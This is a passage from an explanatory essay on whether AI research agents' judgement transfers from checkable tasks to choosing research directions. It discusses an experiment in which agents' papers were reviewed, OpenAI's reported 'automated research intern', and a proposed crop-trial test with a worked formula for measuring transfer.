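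Lack of criticism wasn't the main problem. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised the same objection as Nguyen, but it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for training, but they can't tell whether this one was reliable, because it might have rejected good papers too.

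Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, and no human team attempted them in six days for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when tested on one of the questions, so the failures were probably not due to Opus 4.8 alone. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

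The contrast between good engineering and poor decisions could arise because judgement transfers badly from checkable tasks, or because choosing a research direction is harder than debugging. We can't tell these explanations apart from this experiment because it didn't compare models with different training.

OpenAI also separates the two kinds of work when describing its own progress. In September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's figures show increases in every category of research activity since the start of the year. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents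 were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, but notes that this measures how much work OpenAI gives them, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, but OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

### A decisive test

Kirgis and colleagues came close to a proper test of transfer by withholding the findings from the agents. But the score was a judgement of the agents' papers, and the training did not vary. A better test would compare copies of one model with different training, withhold every outcome in the target field until the copies had made their decisions, and then score those decisions against the outcomes.

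Crop trials would be one suitable source of outcomes. Researchers plant competing varieties side by side, so they find out how each performed, including the ones that an adviser would have rejected. The trials would have to finish after the model's knowledge cutoff. One copy of the model would get no further training, a second would train on mathematics, programming and forecasts about other subjects, and a third would train on the results of earlier crop trials. If $B$, $T$ and $D$ are their scores in that order, the share of the possible improvement that transferred is

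$$\frac{T - B}{D - B}.$$

Suppose the untrained copy picks the better of two varieties 52% of the time, the copy trained elsewhere 58% and the copy trained on crop trials 67%. Training elsewhere then gives 6 of the 15 percentage points gained by training on crop trials, a share of 40%. The researchers would need plenty of trials to measure this, because a six-point difference could easily be luck over 100 decisions but probably wouldn't be over 1,000. They should also test experienced agronomists and a simple formula on the same pairs, and record a confidence level for each choice.

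All three copies would already have read about crops, including the results of many old trials. If the second copy did better than the first, it might have learned to make better use of that reading. This would still be useful transfer, but it might not extend to subjects with little published evidence. Repeating the test in several fields, some with a long published record and some with almost none, would help show whether the improvement depends on published evidence.

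Even then, the researchers could only use fields where somebody eventually sees the results. For decisions whose results nobody ever sees, they would have to extrapolate from how quickly the share fell as fields became less like the training and the published evidence ran out.
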